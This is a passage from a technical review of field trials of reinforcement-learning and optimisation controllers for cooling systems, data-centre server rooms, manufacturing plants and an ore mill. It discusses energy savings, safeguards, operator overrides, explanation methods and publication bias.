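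To measure the saving, the team alternated daily between the policy and the old controller for three months at each site. They discarded data from the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The policy used 9% less energy at a university campus and 13% less at a building with shops and flats. The baseline was fair because engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand. However, the policy saved less in hot weather and at high loads, and the trials covered only part of the year, so the annual saving may differ.

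*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as two live field experiments, which are weaker evidence than a broad, lasting rollout would be.

### Two server rooms in a working data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran their policy for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China. Zhan had also led the DeepThermal work, but this policy controlled the equipment directly. Some of the authors worked for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the study and supported the trials.

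The two server rooms had 10 and 11 air-cooling units, each with a fan and a valve for chilled water. Every five minutes, the policy chose a fan speed and valve opening, both as percentages, for each unit under its control. The software sent these values straight to the equipment, bypassing the PID controllers. Bypassing them avoids setpoints that a PID loop can't reach, but it also means that no PID loop can correct a bad choice before the next update.

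The reward penalised fan power, valve opening and high temperatures. The penalty for a temperature T in the cold aisle, where servers draw in air, was proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

This expression is 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at the 25 °C limit and 1.31 at 26 °C. The penalty therefore favours temperatures below the limit, but a large enough energy saving could outweigh it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may not ensure safety in some conditions.

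Two other terms kept the policy near familiar behaviour. One penalised the squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. The other used a model that predicts changes in the room both forwards and backwards in time, and penalised actions for which the two predictions disagreed.

The software averaged the policy's latest five outputs before sending each command. If the policy's output for a fan rose from 40% to 80% and stayed there, the commands would be 48%, 56%, 64%, 72% and 80%. Since every output lies between 0% and 100%, no command can differ from the previous one by more than 20 percentage points. The averaging also delays the full response to a jump in server load until the fifth command.

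The data-centre operator let the policy control four units in a room, then six, then all of them. The table shows the energy used by all the air-cooling units in each room as a share of the energy used by its servers.

| Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May, PID | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| 7–9 May, policy | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 23–29 September, policy | 3.63% | 5.06% |
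| Late October or November, policy on all units | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The paper reports savings of 14% to 21%. The May results, 14% to 18%, are more reliable because the PID runs used for comparison were only days earlier. The 21% figure compares 24 hours in November with a 7.5-hour PID run on 6 May, and the incoming water, the servers or the equipment could have changed in between.

An 18% saving with only four of Room A's 11 units under the policy is physically plausible. Total cooling-unit power fell from 24.5 to 19.9 kW. If all 11 units had initially drawn equal power, those four would have had to cut theirs by about half. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so slowing the fans by 22% would be enough.

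Two other comparisons avoid the gap of several months. In Room B, the policy controlled four units for 14 days in June, and PID controlled them for 14 days in July. The units used less energy under the policy at every server load. The team also compared the hours before and after the policy took over all the units in each room, and the share fell again. All reported cold-aisle temperatures were below the limit.

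The savings exclude energy used by the chillers, cooling towers and pumps that supply the cold water. They amount to about 1% of the servers' electricity, even when the policy controls all units. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, so it might have shifted some energy use to the water system. Pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the policy took over, which suggests that any shift was small. However, the paper does not report chiller power.

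### Which safeguards mattered

| | DeepThermal | Trane sites | Server rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Valves and baffles, with similar ones merged | 12 settings, including temperatures, flows and equipment counts | Fan speed and valve opening of each unit |
| Hard limits | None described for the policy | 59 limits on actions | Each command between 0% and 100% |
| Rate of change | No limit described | Largest step for each continuous setting; chillers switched at most once every two hours | Average of five outputs |
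| Approval | Operators made every change | Operator switched the policy on | Permission for four units, then six, then all |
| Local control | Existing plant control system | Existing controllers checked and followed the settings | Bypassed for units under the policy |
| Fallback | Operators could ignore the advice | Automatic or manual return to the old rules | None described |

None of these trials shows which safeguards were necessary. Luo and colleagues say they couldn't assess the effect of each measure because the trials were too short and conditions changed too much. Removing a safeguard to find out could also be dangerous in a working plant.

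Zhan and colleagues could experiment more freely on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the cold-aisle temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each server load. Conservative Q-learning, which trains a policy using deliberately low value estimates for unfamiliar actions, saved energy but let the temperature exceed the limit, which appeared only as a penalty in the reward.

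Their own policy stayed within the limit even when they multiplied the temperature penalty by five or ten, and its energy use changed little, so the exact weight seems not to have mattered much on this system. The policy used more energy when they removed the term that compares forward and backward predictions. They did not report testing it without the averaging of commands.

### Overrides and rejected recommendations

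*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators at one car-parts plant overrode 23% of the policies, although all of them had passed the accuracy tests. The authors work for Liveline Technologies, which built the system and funded the study. The evaluation lasted six months and covered 15 policies, but 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so the figure must be a percentage of something else or contain an error. The study is reasonable evidence that overrides happened, but not of how common they are.

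The overrides happened while the team had switched off a term that normally makes up half the weight in a policy's score. This term penalises the average difference between the suggested setpoints and those the plant actually used, so policies that stay close to current practice score better. As printed, the formula averages the signed differences before taking the absolute value, so a policy that suggested setpoints 10 degrees above the plant's half the time and 10 degrees below the other half would have no penalty.

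In an early installation, the suggested setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and a PID controller took over. Operators can reject good setpoints as well as inoperable ones, and Gu and colleagues do not give the reason for each override, so it is unclear which of the rejected setpoints were inoperable.

Operators can also influence the search before it starts. In the 660 MW coal study, Ashraf and colleagues had operators set the tolerances that kept correlated variables together. At Microsoft, data-centre managers could reject an optimiser's suggestions for where to put new server racks. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (2025) reports that managers accepted more suggestions as they grew familiar with the tool and its developers added practical requirements missing from the first model.

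A local controller can override a setpoint automatically. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a month-long trial in a home, where a learned policy sent temperature setpoints to the heat pump's own controller. The heat pump did not always use the setpoint the policy chose. Training on records of these mismatches would link the results to setpoints that never took effect. The researchers recommend removing such records from the training data and perhaps also modelling the thermostat.

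### Explaining a recommendation

Operators may be more willing to follow an optimiser's advice, or better able to spot a mistake in it, if they know the reason for it. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains an optimiser's recommendations for a mill that crushes ore between two rollers. The optimiser chooses the pressure and roller speed that bring throughput and particle size closest to their targets.

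To explain a change in the recommended settings, the method calculates how much each input contributed to it. At an optimum p* with no active limits, the slope of the loss L with respect to the settings p is zero. If an input s changes slightly, the settings must move so that the slope stays zero, which gives

∂p*/∂s = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂p∂s

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to p. Adding up these effects between the old conditions and the new ones gives each input's share of the change. A language model then turns the shares into text. The calculation was more than 40 times faster than a standard method that solves the optimisation problem again and again, and the results were almost identical.

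In one example, the recommended pressure falls from 125 to 122 bar. According to the explanation, a coarser product target lowers it by about 3.5 bar and coarser ore raises it by about 0.5 bar.

In informal feedback, three experts said they wanted the recommendation first, in one sentence, with rounded numbers and no raw contribution scores. They found the explanations helpful, but Darm and colleagues did not test whether operators made better decisions with them.

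The method works only if the optimum is away from every limit. Suppose a mill's throughput is ten times its roller speed, and the speed can't exceed 30. If the target throughput falls from 310 to 280, the best speed falls by 2, from 30 to 28. The formula ignores the limit and gives a fall of 3, from 31 to 28. Darm and colleagues leave problems with active limits to future work, but many plant optima lie at a limit. The gas turbine's impossible setpoint was also at a limit, the lowest fuel flow allowed.

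Even a correct explanation describes only the model's calculation. For the gas turbine, the explanation might have been that less fuel improves efficiency, which is generally true and would have made a bad setpoint sound sensible. An operator would learn more from seeing how far the setpoint is from past operation.

### Baselines, seasons and missing failures

How good a control policy looks can depend heavily on the baseline. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, describes a policy that Silvestri and colleagues trained for a real building. In simulation, the policy controlled temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the building, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

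The teams running these trials usually chose the baseline, the test period and the measure of success themselves. Alternating daily between optimised and ordinary operation removes much of the seasonal effect and suits cooling systems, which settle within hours. A coal unit could alternate between following the optimiser's advice and ordinary operation in a similar way, as long as the team compared periods with the same load and coal.

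Most policies never reach this stage. The same review cites Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies of building control they examined had used a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the development of algorithms, and that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy with the energy actually saved.

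Published trials are probably a favourable sample too. Companies have little reason to publish trials in which operators switched the optimiser off after a week, and none of the power-plant or cooling papers described here reports an abandoned installation. The average published saving is therefore likely to exceed the average saving in practice, for much the same reason that a solver's best prediction is usually too optimistic.
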